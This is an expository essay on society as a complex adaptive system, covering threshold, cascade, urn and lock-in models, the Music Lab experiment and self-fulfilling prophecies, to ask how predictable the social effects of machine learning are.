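# Society as a complex adaptive system, and what this means for predicting the social effects of machine learning

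## What makes society a complex adaptive system

A complex adaptive system is a collection of many interacting agents that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. The agents can be cells, ants, traders or governments. Biologists apply the term to immune systems, and social scientists to human groups. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, did much to spread the idea, and its glossary entry *complex adaptive system* includes the economy, corporations and societies among its examples.

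The idea matters for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs pick up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out, because it opens an argument about caution. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Society is a complex adaptive system.
2. Complex adaptive systems are hard to predict.
3. The social effects of machine learning are hard to predict, because they unfold inside such a system.
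4. This uncertainty bears on whether developers and governments should weigh possible harms before a system goes into use.

Each step can be wrong even if the earlier steps are correct. A sociologist might agree that society fits the definition but point out that large parts of social life recur very regularly, such as rush hours and seasonal changes in retail sales. Someone else might agree that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do to a society, but argue that the benefits are as hard to foresee as the harms, so uncertainty is no reason either to delay the technology or to speed it up. The last step also requires a value judgement, which cannot be derived from facts about systems.

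### Engines, gases and storms

Calling society a complex adaptive system is informative only if some systems don't fit the definition. A jet engine is complicated, but it is not a complex adaptive system. It has thousands of parts, and few people understand them all, but each part has a fixed function. Apart from wear, a turbine blade responds to heat and pressure in much the same way on every flight, so engineers can study the parts separately, work out how they fit together and calculate the thrust before the engine runs.

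Having many parts does not make a system unpredictable either, and sometimes it makes prediction easier. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, illustrated this with billiard balls in *Science and Complexity* (1948). Physicists using nineteenth-century mechanics could calculate the motion of one ball on a table, and with some labour two or three, but ten or fifteen were unmanageable. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem gets easier again, because statistics can answer useful questions, such as how many balls per second hit a given stretch of the rail. The same approach works for the molecules of a gas. Weaver called such cases disorganized complexity, because the statistical method works only if the balls move helter-skelter. If someone lined them up and set them rolling in parallel, they would never collide, and the averages would be misleading. A life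 insurance company relies on the same condition to predict quite dependably how many customers will die in a given period, even though it does not know when any particular customer will.

The weather is closer to society than either of these. It is nonlinear, which means that effects are out of proportion to their causes, so a slight difference in today's air can become a large difference in next week's. But the air does not learn. It follows the same physical laws after a storm as before, and the storm takes the same track whether or not anyone has published a forecast. Drivers who hear a forecast of heavy traffic, however, may take another road. A complex system is adaptive when its parts can respond in this way, and respond differently next time.

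### How the idea developed

Weaver used the term organized complexity for a neglected class of problems between those with two or three billiard balls and those with millions. The way their variables are interrelated distinguishes these problems more than the number of variables does. His example from economics was the price of wheat, which depends on a substantial number of factors that are interrelated in a non-random way. He put the behaviour of a labour union or a racial minority in the same class, and thought it called for more than the mathematics of averages. He wrote that science had to learn to handle such problems over the next fifty years, and he hoped that electronic computers and teams drawn from several disciplines would make that possible. Only later did people treat organized complexity as a reason for modesty.

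In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek took up Weaver's distinction and asked what kind of knowledge a science of organized complexity could provide. He argued that statistics would not work because it treats the elements it counts as if they had no systematic connection with one another, and in a market or a mind those connections are what needs explaining. A theory can describe how the elements interact and what general form the result will take. But to predict a particular outcome, such as the price of a good on a given day, an observer would have to know the circumstances of everyone whose decisions affect it, including what they know and what they plan. Nobody can gather all of that information, so the theory allows only pattern prediction, which gives the kind or range of outcome but not the particular outcome.

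Hayek's model of a respectable science that predicts patterns was the theory of evolution by natural selection. The theory rules out a great deal, although biologists cannot use it to predict which species will appear next. Hayek remarked that they would have to give it up if horses suddenly began to bear winged foals. A pattern prediction is therefore testable, though it is harder to refute than a prediction of the exact result because it rules out less.

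Ten years later, in his Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that investigators in economics and other fields that deal with essentially complex phenomena can obtain numbers for only some aspects of the events they want to explain. His example was the belief that governments can secure full employment by keeping total spending at the right level. He conceded that this was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative evidence, but held that it was false. Keynesian economists would reject the example, but Hayek's general warning does not depend on it. He warned that people can overlook an important factor nobody has measured in favor of one they can measure.

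*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, Scheall's study of Hayek's method, distinguishes a lack of data from a defect in theory. A model of a complex phenomenon may leave out so much that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. Larger datasets may therefore not be enough to make society predictable, because they do not identify the relationships that a model has missed.

Hayek's claim is also weaker than people sometimes think, because it does not imply deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. The life insurer's actuaries agree on both. Someone with a good pattern prediction may also avoid deep uncertainty, because people can agree on a reliable range and plan around it. Hayek's claim does not settle whether the makers of a new technology have a usable range or face deep uncertainty, and the answer may differ from one effect to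 another.

The phrase "complex adaptive system" came from sociology. *An introduction to "Society as a complex adaptive system"* points out that Walter Buckley, an American sociologist, was using it by 1968, well before the Santa Fe Institute existed. Buckley thought that societies respond to disturbance by building new structure. He wanted to displace a view that went back to Vilfredo Pareto, an economist who had written his thesis on the equilibrium of elastic solids. Pareto held that a society, like an elastic solid, returns to its former state after a moderate disturbance. In *Society as a complex adaptive system*, Buckley counted this among several models that had outlived their usefulness, along with the comparison of society to an organism that holds its internal conditions steady. The difference matters for prediction because, if Pareto were right, a forecaster could ignore most shocks,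 and a new technology would have almost no long-run effect.

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, described complex adaptive systems in terms that a programmer could implement. His *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006) lists four features that they share. Many agents send and receive signals at the same time. Their actions are conditional, in the form "if this signal is present, do that". They combine small groups of rules, like subroutines in a program, to handle new situations. They also change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance. Holland concluded that adding up the behaviour of the parts does not give the behaviour of the whole, because the interactions need study too, and that solving equations for a resting point is of limited use when agents keep inventing new rules.

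Holland thought that chaos, the extreme sensitivity to starting conditions that limits weather forecasts, was only occasionally influential in complex adaptive systems. Agents continually revise their information, much as forecasters feed fresh measurements into their models. If he was right, the argument that society is unpredictable has to be based on how agents adapt rather than on a comparison with the weather.

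Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics and co-founder of the Santa Fe Institute, described adaptation from the agent's point of view. In his account, as summarised for a seminar in *Murray Gell-Mann* (Boda, 2020), a complex adaptive system gathers data about itself and its surroundings, finds regularities in them, and compresses those regularities into a "schema", a working model for predicting and guiding action. Real-world results then raise or lower that schema's standing against competing schemata. Adaptation happens at three levels. An agent can apply an existing schema to a new situation, revise the schema, or disappear while agents with better schemata survive.

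### Whether society fits

Human societies contain many agents who act on one another's signals. Weaver's wheat market is one example. A farmer in one country decides what to plant by looking at a price that millers, bakers, shippers and other farmers are also changing as they watch one another. Holland (1993) called complex adaptive systems "above all 'social' systems", whatever their agents are made of.

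Societies also contain feedback, in which an effect influences its own cause, either damping or amplifying it. When a new motorway opens, for example, drivers switch to it because it is faster. Their arrival slows it down, which damps the movement until the motorway offers no advantage over the old road. A bank run is amplifying, because withdrawals weaken the bank and give the remaining depositors a reason to withdraw. Damping makes the outcome easier to predict, since many different starting points lead to the same result, but amplification makes it harder, since even a rumour can cause a bank to fail.

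Agents adapt in the stronger sense when they revise their rules as well as apply them. Spam control, which Holland listed among the practical problems that complex adaptive systems pose, is an example. When a filter blocks messages that contain certain words, senders misspell the words. The filter's designers respond to the misspellings, and the senders try something else. An engineer who measured the filter's success in its first week would learn little about its success in its second year.

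The remaining feature is emergence, in which interactions among the parts produce a pattern in the whole that nobody can infer by studying the parts separately. One model has become the standard example.

### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how much segregation individual choices could produce without organised exclusion. He placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in a row in random order, each representing a person whose neighbourhood is the four nearest people on either side. Everyone wants at least half of these eight neighbours to be of their own kind. Anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the nearest point in the row that meets this demand, squeezing in between the people there. The dissatisfied take turns from left to right, without anticipating anyone else's moves, and people who become dissatisfied because of these moves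 get their turn afterwards.

At the start, 26 of the 70 were discontented. After two rounds everyone was content, and the row had become six solid blocks of about twelve members each. The share of neighbours who were of the same kind was now 81.5%, and 30 people had no neighbour of the other kind. Nobody had asked for this much separation, and alternating stars and zeros would have given everyone exactly the half they wanted.

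Schelling then moved to two dimensions, placing 138 counters on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. A counter's neighbours were now those on the eight surrounding squares. The rule was again that at least half of them had to be its own colour, and a counter that fell short moved to the nearest vacant square that met the rule. In the random starting position, about 10% of the counters had no neighbour of the other colour. That share rose to about 40% when Schelling worked outwards from the centre of the board, and to two-thirds when he began again from the same position but worked from the upper left corner.

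Schelling's model illustrates Hayek's claim. Schelling observed that the order of moves greatly affected the particular outcome but had little effect on its character. Someone who knew the rule could have forecast marked segregation with some confidence, but could not have said which squares each group would occupy without also knowing the order of moves. Still, the gap between 40% and two-thirds shows that "character" is a loose word. The direction of change was robust but its size was not, and for many practical decisions people need to know the size.

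The same board shows nonlinearity. With equal numbers of each colour, raising the share of like neighbours that people demanded from about one-third to one-half raised the resulting ratio of like to unlike neighbours from less than 1.5 to more than 4. Random placement would make 50% of neighbours alike, so the excess over chance rose from less than ten percentage points to at least thirty. Schelling gave three reasons, which compound. A stronger demand makes more people discontented initially. It also makes each of them settle among more of their own kind, which gives those already there more like neighbours. Finally, it makes each move more likely to unsettle people who had been content.

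Different preferences could also produce similar patterns. In another run, each counter wanted three like neighbours out of eight and treated a neighbour of the other colour the same as an empty square. Like neighbours still came to just over 75%, and 38% of the counters had no neighbours of the other colour, which is close to the result of the run from the centre. An observer who saw only the final boards could not have told the two sets of preferences apart. When Schelling gave the counters an upper as well as a lower limit on like neighbours, so that they wanted some mixture, the board took many more moves to settle. The resulting patterns were different but could look just as far from random, with patches of empty squares that neither colour would enter.

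Schelling's game is limited as evidence about real societies. He moved the counters by hand, called his samples too small for serious generalisation, and doubted that the quantities had any counterpart in the living world. The counters are also less adaptive than people. They respond to one another, which is the lowest of Gell-Mann's three levels, but their demands never change and they don't learn from moving. The model therefore demonstrates emergence among agents with fixed rules, whereas people in a real society also revise their rules.

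Opinions differ sharply on whether the model explains actual racial segregation in the United States. The online notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls it extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how American segregation came about. In the model's favour, *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* cites accumulated findings that all major racial and ethnic groups hold preferences at least as strong as the mild ones Schelling assumed. These findings support his assumption about preferences, but they do not show that such preferences produced the segregation. Organised exclusion and differences in income could also have produced it, and Schelling deliberately left both out. He said that both might matter more than his own subject on grounds of civil rights and social equity. The historical dispute does not affect the use of the model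 here, because a possible mechanism is enough to show that mild individual preferences can add up to a collective result that no one sought.

### Adaptive as a whole, or in its parts

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguishes two senses of "adaptive" in *Two Meanings of Complex Adaptive Systems* (2016). In the first, which he labels CAS1, the system is adaptive as a whole because its parts work together to make it function well. His examples are a brain, an immune system and an ant colony. In the second, CAS2, the system consists of agents who each follow an adaptive strategy, but the whole may not function well. An ecosystem of many species is his example. Wilson argues that a system becomes adaptive as a whole only if selection has acted on whole systems. Ant colonies meet this condition because better-organised colonies outlasted and outbred worse ones. By contrast, selection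 among the parts tends to undermine the organisation of the whole.

Society clearly fits the definition of CAS2, because commuters, firms, politicians and spammers all adjust their conduct to what others do, for their own purposes. Whether any society is also CAS1 is disputed. Believers in an invisible hand, the idea that pursuing private gain serves the common good, come close to saying that it is, as did the sociologists who compared society to a healthy organism. Wilson's rule is hard to satisfy here, because it requires societies to have competed as wholes, for long enough and with enough continuity in their institutions, for the better-functioning ones to prevail. Traffic jams and bank runs show at least that individuals can adapt cleverly and still produce a bad result for the group.

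Adaptation can also go wrong within a single agent. Gell-Mann noted that systems that search for regularities often mistake randomness for them, and he attributed much superstition to this. He added that when circumstances change much faster than a system can respond, it keeps traits that suited earlier conditions.

The argument that social effects are hard to predict needs only CAS2. If anything makes forecasting difficult, it is that agents respond to one another and revise their rules, whether or not the whole benefits. Proof that society is adaptive as a whole would weaken the argument, because self-correction can make a system easier to predict. A doctor can predict a healthy patient's temperature tomorrow to within about a degree, without knowing what any single cell will do, because the body corrects departures from the norm. A society that corrected itself comparably well would absorb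 many of the shocks of a new technology, and a forecaster could rely on that.

### The complaint that the label fits everything

Critics fairly complain that the term "complex adaptive system" is poorly defined. Berrisford (2017), in *Complex adaptive systems*, calls the phrase a strange compound and objects that people use it while leaving its component words ambiguous or undefined. Gell-Mann (1994), one of the field's founders, acknowledged in *Complex Adaptive Systems* that the groups at Santa Fe had adopted different vocabularies. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he remarked that what he called a complex adaptive system, Holland would call an adaptive agent. A single trader is a complex adaptive system in Gell-Mann's usage, while in Holland's the trader is one component and the market is the system. Popular lists of examples are broader still and include embryos, power grids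 and even the climate, although the climate, like a storm, does not qualify under the definition used here.

Holland was not worried that "complex adaptive system" lacks a sharp definition. He pointed out that biology advances rapidly without sharp definitions of "life" or "species". That is a good defence of the research, but a weaker defence of the argument about machine learning. The research needs the label only to mark out a field of study, while the argument uses it to support a conclusion about what people can foresee.

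Some effects can be predicted even in a complex adaptive system. The immune system is a standard example of one, and doctors have good reason to expect that most of the children they vaccinate will gain protection. Holland used vaccines as an example of a "lever point", a place where a simple intervention has a lasting and directed effect. He believed that every carefully studied complex adaptive system had such points, but said there was not yet a theory of where to look for them. Levels of the same system also change at different speeds. In *Complex Adaptive Systems: A Primer*, Holland observed that world economies change much more slowly than the departments of a company, so a forecast that is hopeless at one level might be reasonable at another.

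The first step of the argument, that society is a complex adaptive system, holds in the modest sense of CAS2, but it identifies only a possible source of unpredictability. Whether this source does make society unpredictable, and how much, depends on particular mechanisms, each of which needs its own evidence. Thresholds and path dependence can let small or early differences decide large outcomes, and people can react to predictions or rules made about them.

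## How interaction turns small differences into large ones

Whether a worker joins a strike often depends on how many colleagues have already joined, because an employer can dismiss a few strikers more easily than a whole workforce. In Granovetter (1978), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At the threshold, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The theory applies to any choice between two options that depends on how many others choose each one, such as voting for a candidate, adopting birth control or leaving a lecture early.

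### A crowd of one hundred

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

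If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still gets broken, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference too small for any survey of the crowd's mood to detect. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe the first event as a crowd of radicals running riot and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

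The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing at the first level r where F(r) = r. The average threshold does not appear in the rule. The outcome depends on the whole distribution, and a gap near the bottom can cut off everyone above it.

Evenly spaced thresholds are contrived, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution. He kept the average threshold at 25 and increased the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to around six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100. He could explain the jump mathematically, but he saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

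Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose the thresholds in a city are evenly spread and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of these crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% will contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with a single rioter. Half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others drawn from the same population may produce dozens. Two cities with identical populations can have very different histories of rioting, and an analyst who tries to explain this by comparing the populations will find no difference between them.

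This result comes from a model and depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Someone with a threshold of 2 will never join a lone rioter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people make occasional errors, at an average rate of 3%, by joining a little early or hanging back when they would normally join. They used the bell-shaped distribution at its critical spread. With exact thresholds, almost everyone had rioted in a quarter of crowds, and the riot had fizzled out in the rest. With errors, every crowd reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined early at each point where the riot would have stalled. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before.

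Individual quirks can therefore make a large group more predictable, which is a real objection to reasoning directly from a crowd of 100 to a society of millions. But when Macy and Evtushenko gave people a weaker interest in joining, the same errors sometimes produced an instigator where there would otherwise have been none, so crowds that had reliably stayed quiet became harder to predict.

### When a cascade spreads

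In a city, nobody can see what everyone else is doing. The sociologist Duncan Watts adapted the threshold idea to this situation in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). Each person in his model watches only a few neighbours in a network and acts once a certain fraction of them have acted. A cascade is a chain in which each person's action triggers the next person's. Watts wanted to know when one person could start a cascade that spreads through a large part of the network.

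Suppose that everyone's threshold is 18%. A person with five neighbours will act as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A person with six neighbours will not, because one in six is less than 17%. Watts called people whom a single neighbour can tip "vulnerable". A lone starter can set off a very large cascade only if vulnerable people are linked to one another across the network. In symbols, the condition is

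Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

where pₖ is the share of people with k neighbours, ρₖ is the probability that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing both sides by z makes the meaning clearer. The left side becomes the average number of new people whom the cascade reaches through each person it has just reached, counting zero for anyone who is not vulnerable. If that number is above one, the cascade can grow, much as an epidemic does when each patient infects more than one other person.

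Large cascades do not occur in networks with very few ties or very many. When people have fewer than about one neighbour on average, the network breaks into fragments and influence cannot spread between them. If they have many, one active neighbour is too small a share of the total to change what a person does. With a threshold of 18%, large cascades were possible only up to an average of a little over six neighbours.

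Watts ran 1,000 trials just inside the upper limit, on networks of 1,000 people. Almost every disturbance died out close to where it began, but one spread through the entire network. Nothing distinguished that disturbance beforehand from the other 999. Someone who had watched only the uneventful trials would have concluded, with plenty of supporting data, that the system was very stable.

How much it helps to recruit the best-connected people also depends on the density of ties. In sparse networks, these people are much more likely than average to set off a large cascade, but near the upper limit they have little advantage. A marketer or campaigner would therefore need to know the shape of the network before deciding whom to approach.

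Watts used random networks because they are mathematically convenient, though he acknowledged they are not very realistic. He also lacked data on the sizes of real cascades, which researchers could later measure on platforms such as Twitter. His model shows how rare, enormous cascades could arise from ordinary disturbances, but it does not show how often they do.

### The urn

Thresholds help explain whether a riot or a fashion takes off. When songs or products compete, small differences can also grow through cumulative advantage, in which whatever is ahead attracts more support because it is ahead. The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn, which probability theorists have studied for more than a century (Mailler 2023, *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*).

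An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with a probability of two-thirds. After two draws the urn holds four balls, and the three possible mixtures (three red, two of each, three blue) each have a probability of one-third. After n draws, every number of red balls from 1 to n + 1 has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). When the urn has grown to 100 balls, it is as likely to contain one red ball as 50.

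If a fair coin decided the colour of each new ball instead, the share of red would settle near one-half in almost every run. The share in a Pólya urn also settles, because one more ball among 100 moves it by less than a percentage point, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. Even someone who understands the urn perfectly can only guess the final share before the first draw, but if they wait until there are 100 balls and see that 70 are red, they can be fairly confident that it will be within ten percentage points of 70%.

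In Pólya's urn, a colour's chance of gaining the next ball equals its current share, so a colour with 70% of the balls has a 70% chance. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general version, in which the chance can be any function of the current share. If a colour with 70% of the balls has, say, a 90% chance of gaining the next one, small leads grow much faster and one colour can end up with nearly all the balls. Several groups discovered this version independently, including the economist W. Brian Arthur and two colleagues in 1983.

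### Competing technologies

Arthur thought that many technologies behave like the second kind of urn. He modelled this in Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1989. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more attractive as more people use it, for example because engineers learn from experience and improve it.

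Suppose that each adopter values their preferred technology, A or B, 9 points above the other when neither has any users, and that each existing user adds 2 points to a technology's value. An adopter who prefers B will still choose it when A is four users ahead, because A's lead adds only 8 points. When A is five users ahead, its lead adds 10 points, so that adopter chooses A. From then on everyone chooses A, whichever technology they prefer, an outcome Arthur called lock-in.

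Until one technology is five users ahead, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. On average, one technology gets that far ahead after 25 adopters, even if a million more have yet to choose. If the first three adopters all prefer A, which happens one time in eight, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%.

If an observer of this market knows everyone's preferences and exactly how each technology improves with use, but not the order in which people arrive, they can predict that one technology will take over but not which one. In Hayek's terms, this is a pattern prediction rather than a prediction of a particular outcome.

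The result disappears under other conditions. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the best dam sites fill up, so its returns diminish with use. In Arthur's model, two technologies with diminishing returns end up sharing the market equally, whatever order adopters arrive in. Two competing technologies can also both survive when the gains from experience run out. Whether early chance matters therefore depends on facts about each technology that people can often investigate in advance.

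Lock-in can also favour the worse technology. Suppose that all adopters have the same taste, that technology A starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each user, and that B starts at 8 and gains 3. Everyone chooses A, although after ten users B would be worth 38 points and A only 20. Anyone who knew these numbers could have predicted this with certainty. The claims that markets lock in inferior technologies and that nobody can predict the winner therefore need separate evidence.

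### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example is the standard English keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. As Arthur tells the story, the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that his machine's typebars would jam less often. The Remington factory produced about 1,000 of the machines, employers bought them, typists learned the layout and schools taught it. The layout stayed after the jamming problem disappeared, and the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932 and reportedly much faster, never displaced it.

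*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, presents QWERTY as a plain case of an inferior technology winning. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the tests favouring Dvorak's keyboard were badly controlled, and that Dvorak, who stood to profit, may have been involved in one of them. They gave more weight to a 1956 study for the US government, in which typists needed weeks of practice on the Dvorak layout to regain their old speed and then improved less than typists given extra training on QWERTY. They also argued that the owner of a much better standard could profit by paying people to switch. Arthur's model excludes this because nobody in it owns or promotes either technology.

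If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY is poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad technologies. The layout may still be path-dependent in a weaker sense, since a machine with a different jamming problem might have led to a different layout, but then the choice that chance made hardly mattered. Arthur gave a similar example. Some early clocks, including Uccello's clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral, ran anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. Nobody in 1433 could have been sure which direction would win, but the outcome has left no one worse off today.

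### Why better measurement may buy little time

People sometimes call any process with large effects from small causes "chaotic", but mathematicians use the word more narrowly. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present state grows exponentially, at least until it is as large as the system allows. If the initial error is δ₀, the error after time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches some level Δ that the user cannot tolerate. That happens at time

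T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Halving the initial error adds one doubling time, (ln 2)/λ, to T, however accurate the original measurement was, because the smaller error must double once to reach the size of the old one and then grows as before. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 64 times the initial error of the current instruments. The forecast then lasts for six doublings, or twelve days. Instruments twice as accurate would extend it to fourteen days, but extending it to twenty-four would require instruments 64 times as accurate.

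Nobody has shown that society is chaotic in this strict sense. To estimate λ, researchers would need to compare histories that started from almost the same state and followed the same rules, but society has only one history. Outside shocks also make it hard to measure how small errors grow, and people change the rules they follow.

Path dependence also does not imply chaos. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page's short introduction to Arthur's article, treats path dependence and sensitivity to initial conditions as different properties. A chaotic system becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks, and a new measurement only allows prediction over another period of the same limited length. Arthur's market is hard to predict at the beginning and easy once one technology has locked in. Waiting therefore helps a forecaster much more in Arthur's market, although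 by then it may be too late to change the result.

### Eight versions of the same market

The models are hard to test against real history, which runs only once. When a song becomes a hit, nobody can release it again to the same public to see whether it would have failed. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the Music Lab experiment, which got around this problem by creating several histories at the same time.

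The experiment had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website popular with American teenagers. Each saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands and could listen to, rate and download them for free. One-fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, and each world had about 700 participants.

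Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with stronger social influence the second time. The first run had 7,149 participants and showed the songs in a grid, in random order, with the download counts beside them. The second run had 7,192 participants, and the songs in the eight worlds appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

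The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where nobody knew what others had chosen. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has all the downloads. To measure unpredictability, they calculated the difference between each song's market shares in two worlds, then averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds and over all 48 songs. A score of 0 would mean that every song had the same market share in every world.

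Luck alone would produce some differences between worlds. Those in the first run had only about 830 downloads each, or 17 per song. Salganik and colleagues allowed for this by splitting the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measuring how much the halves differed. In both runs, the worlds differed from one another by more than the halves did. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Inequality and unpredictability were higher in the second run, where popularity was displayed more prominently.

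The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in market share, because they could be moderate successes or runaway hits, while songs of middling quality varied most in rank. Salganik and colleagues suggested that experts fail to pick hits because the songs and the audience do not determine the outcome in advance, so knowing more about either would not remove the uncertainty.

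Comparisons between the two runs are less reliable than comparisons within each. Sorting the songs gave the popular ones a better position on the page as well as a reputation, and people may click on whatever comes first. The participants also changed, from 36% female in the first run to 74% in the second, though the researchers did not think this affected the results much. The position effect is harder to rule out, but it matters less for forecasting a real market, since online shops also put their bestsellers at the top.

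In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested how much false popularity could help a song. After a ranking had formed, they inverted it for some later participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity was self-fulfilling, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

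### From songs to technologies

Music Lab is strong evidence that the same public, offered the same products, can produce different winners. No survey of real bestsellers could establish this, because it would cover only one outcome, while the experiment compared eight worlds. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust after-the-fact explanations, since a critic in each world could have written a convincing account of why the leading song deserved to lead.

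The size of the effect does not carry over to technologies. Participants risked only a few minutes on a free song, whereas a hospital that buys a records system lives with it for years and will probably run trials and consult other hospitals first. Such care should give quality more influence than it had among the songs. On the other hand, a messaging service is useless without other users, while a song sounds the same however many people have downloaded it. The experiment had no increasing returns of this kind, and they could make an early lead far more decisive. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and reviews add to it and people can talk to one another.

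The Music Lab experiment measured which song won, but the harm or benefit of a technology may depend very little on which product wins. If two messaging services with nearly the same features compete, their effects on family life or politics may be much the same whichever one prevails. Inequality in Music Lab rose above the independent level in every world, so someone could have reliably predicted that a few songs would dominate without knowing which ones. Uncertainty about the winner makes the social effects uncertain only when the rivals differ in ways that matter to the people who use them or live with the results, such as how much personal data they collect or how easily a user can leave.

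## How people change in response to predictions and rules

The listeners in Music Lab reacted to a record of what other people had already done. People, unlike storms, also react to predictions. A minister who predicts a petrol shortage can cause one by prompting drivers to fill their tanks. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would invalidate itself, because people's reactions to it would change the result.

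### Prophecies that change the outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton told a parable about a sound bank that fails in 1932 because its depositors hear that it is insolvent. He contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is the same whatever astronomers predict. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The prophet can then cite events as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

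Merton was mainly concerned with race. White trade unionists in the United States justified excluding Black workers by saying that they broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many other jobs, took the work that employers offered them during strikes. A statistician studying records from that period would have found a real correlation between race and strikebreaking, and could easily have drawn the same conclusion as the unionists. Merton's evidence against that conclusion was that Black strikebreakers almost disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black members. The comparison is loose, since those industries may have differed in other ways, but it is the right kind of test because it examines cases where people stopped acting on the belief.

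Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal" or self-defeating prophecy, only in a footnote. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the everyday example of traffic forecasts, which become less accurate when drivers avoid the predicted congestion.

A forecaster's record can therefore make useful forecasts look wrong and harmful ones look accurate. An epidemic warning that persuades people to stay at home will look exaggerated, however many lives it saved. Suppose, on the other hand, that a hospital's model predicts that patients with a certain tumour will die soon with or without treatment. Doctors stop treating them, the patients die soon, and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) characterises mathematically a set of medical models that harm a group of patients without the harm counting against their accuracy.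 It also shows that if a model's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after doctors start using it, the model is useless for their decisions, because it has changed nothing.

### Policies and targets

A government policy can change people's behaviour even without a published forecast. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the common practice of using relationships in past data to predict the effects of a new policy. Those relationships reflect the choices people found sensible under the old policy. When the policy changes, people choose differently, so the relationships shift just as the government starts to rely on them.

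The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. A government might conclude from the curve that it can create more jobs by accepting more inflation. But once firms and workers expect the higher inflation, they build it into prices and wages. The extra jobs then disappear and the inflation stays. Economists disagree about how much this explains the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together, but the Lucas critique does not depend on the answer. The critique is also narrower than Morgenstern's objection, because Lucas accepted using old data to forecast next year under the same policy and objected only to using it to forecast what happens after the rules change. A new technology can change people's options as much as a new policy does.

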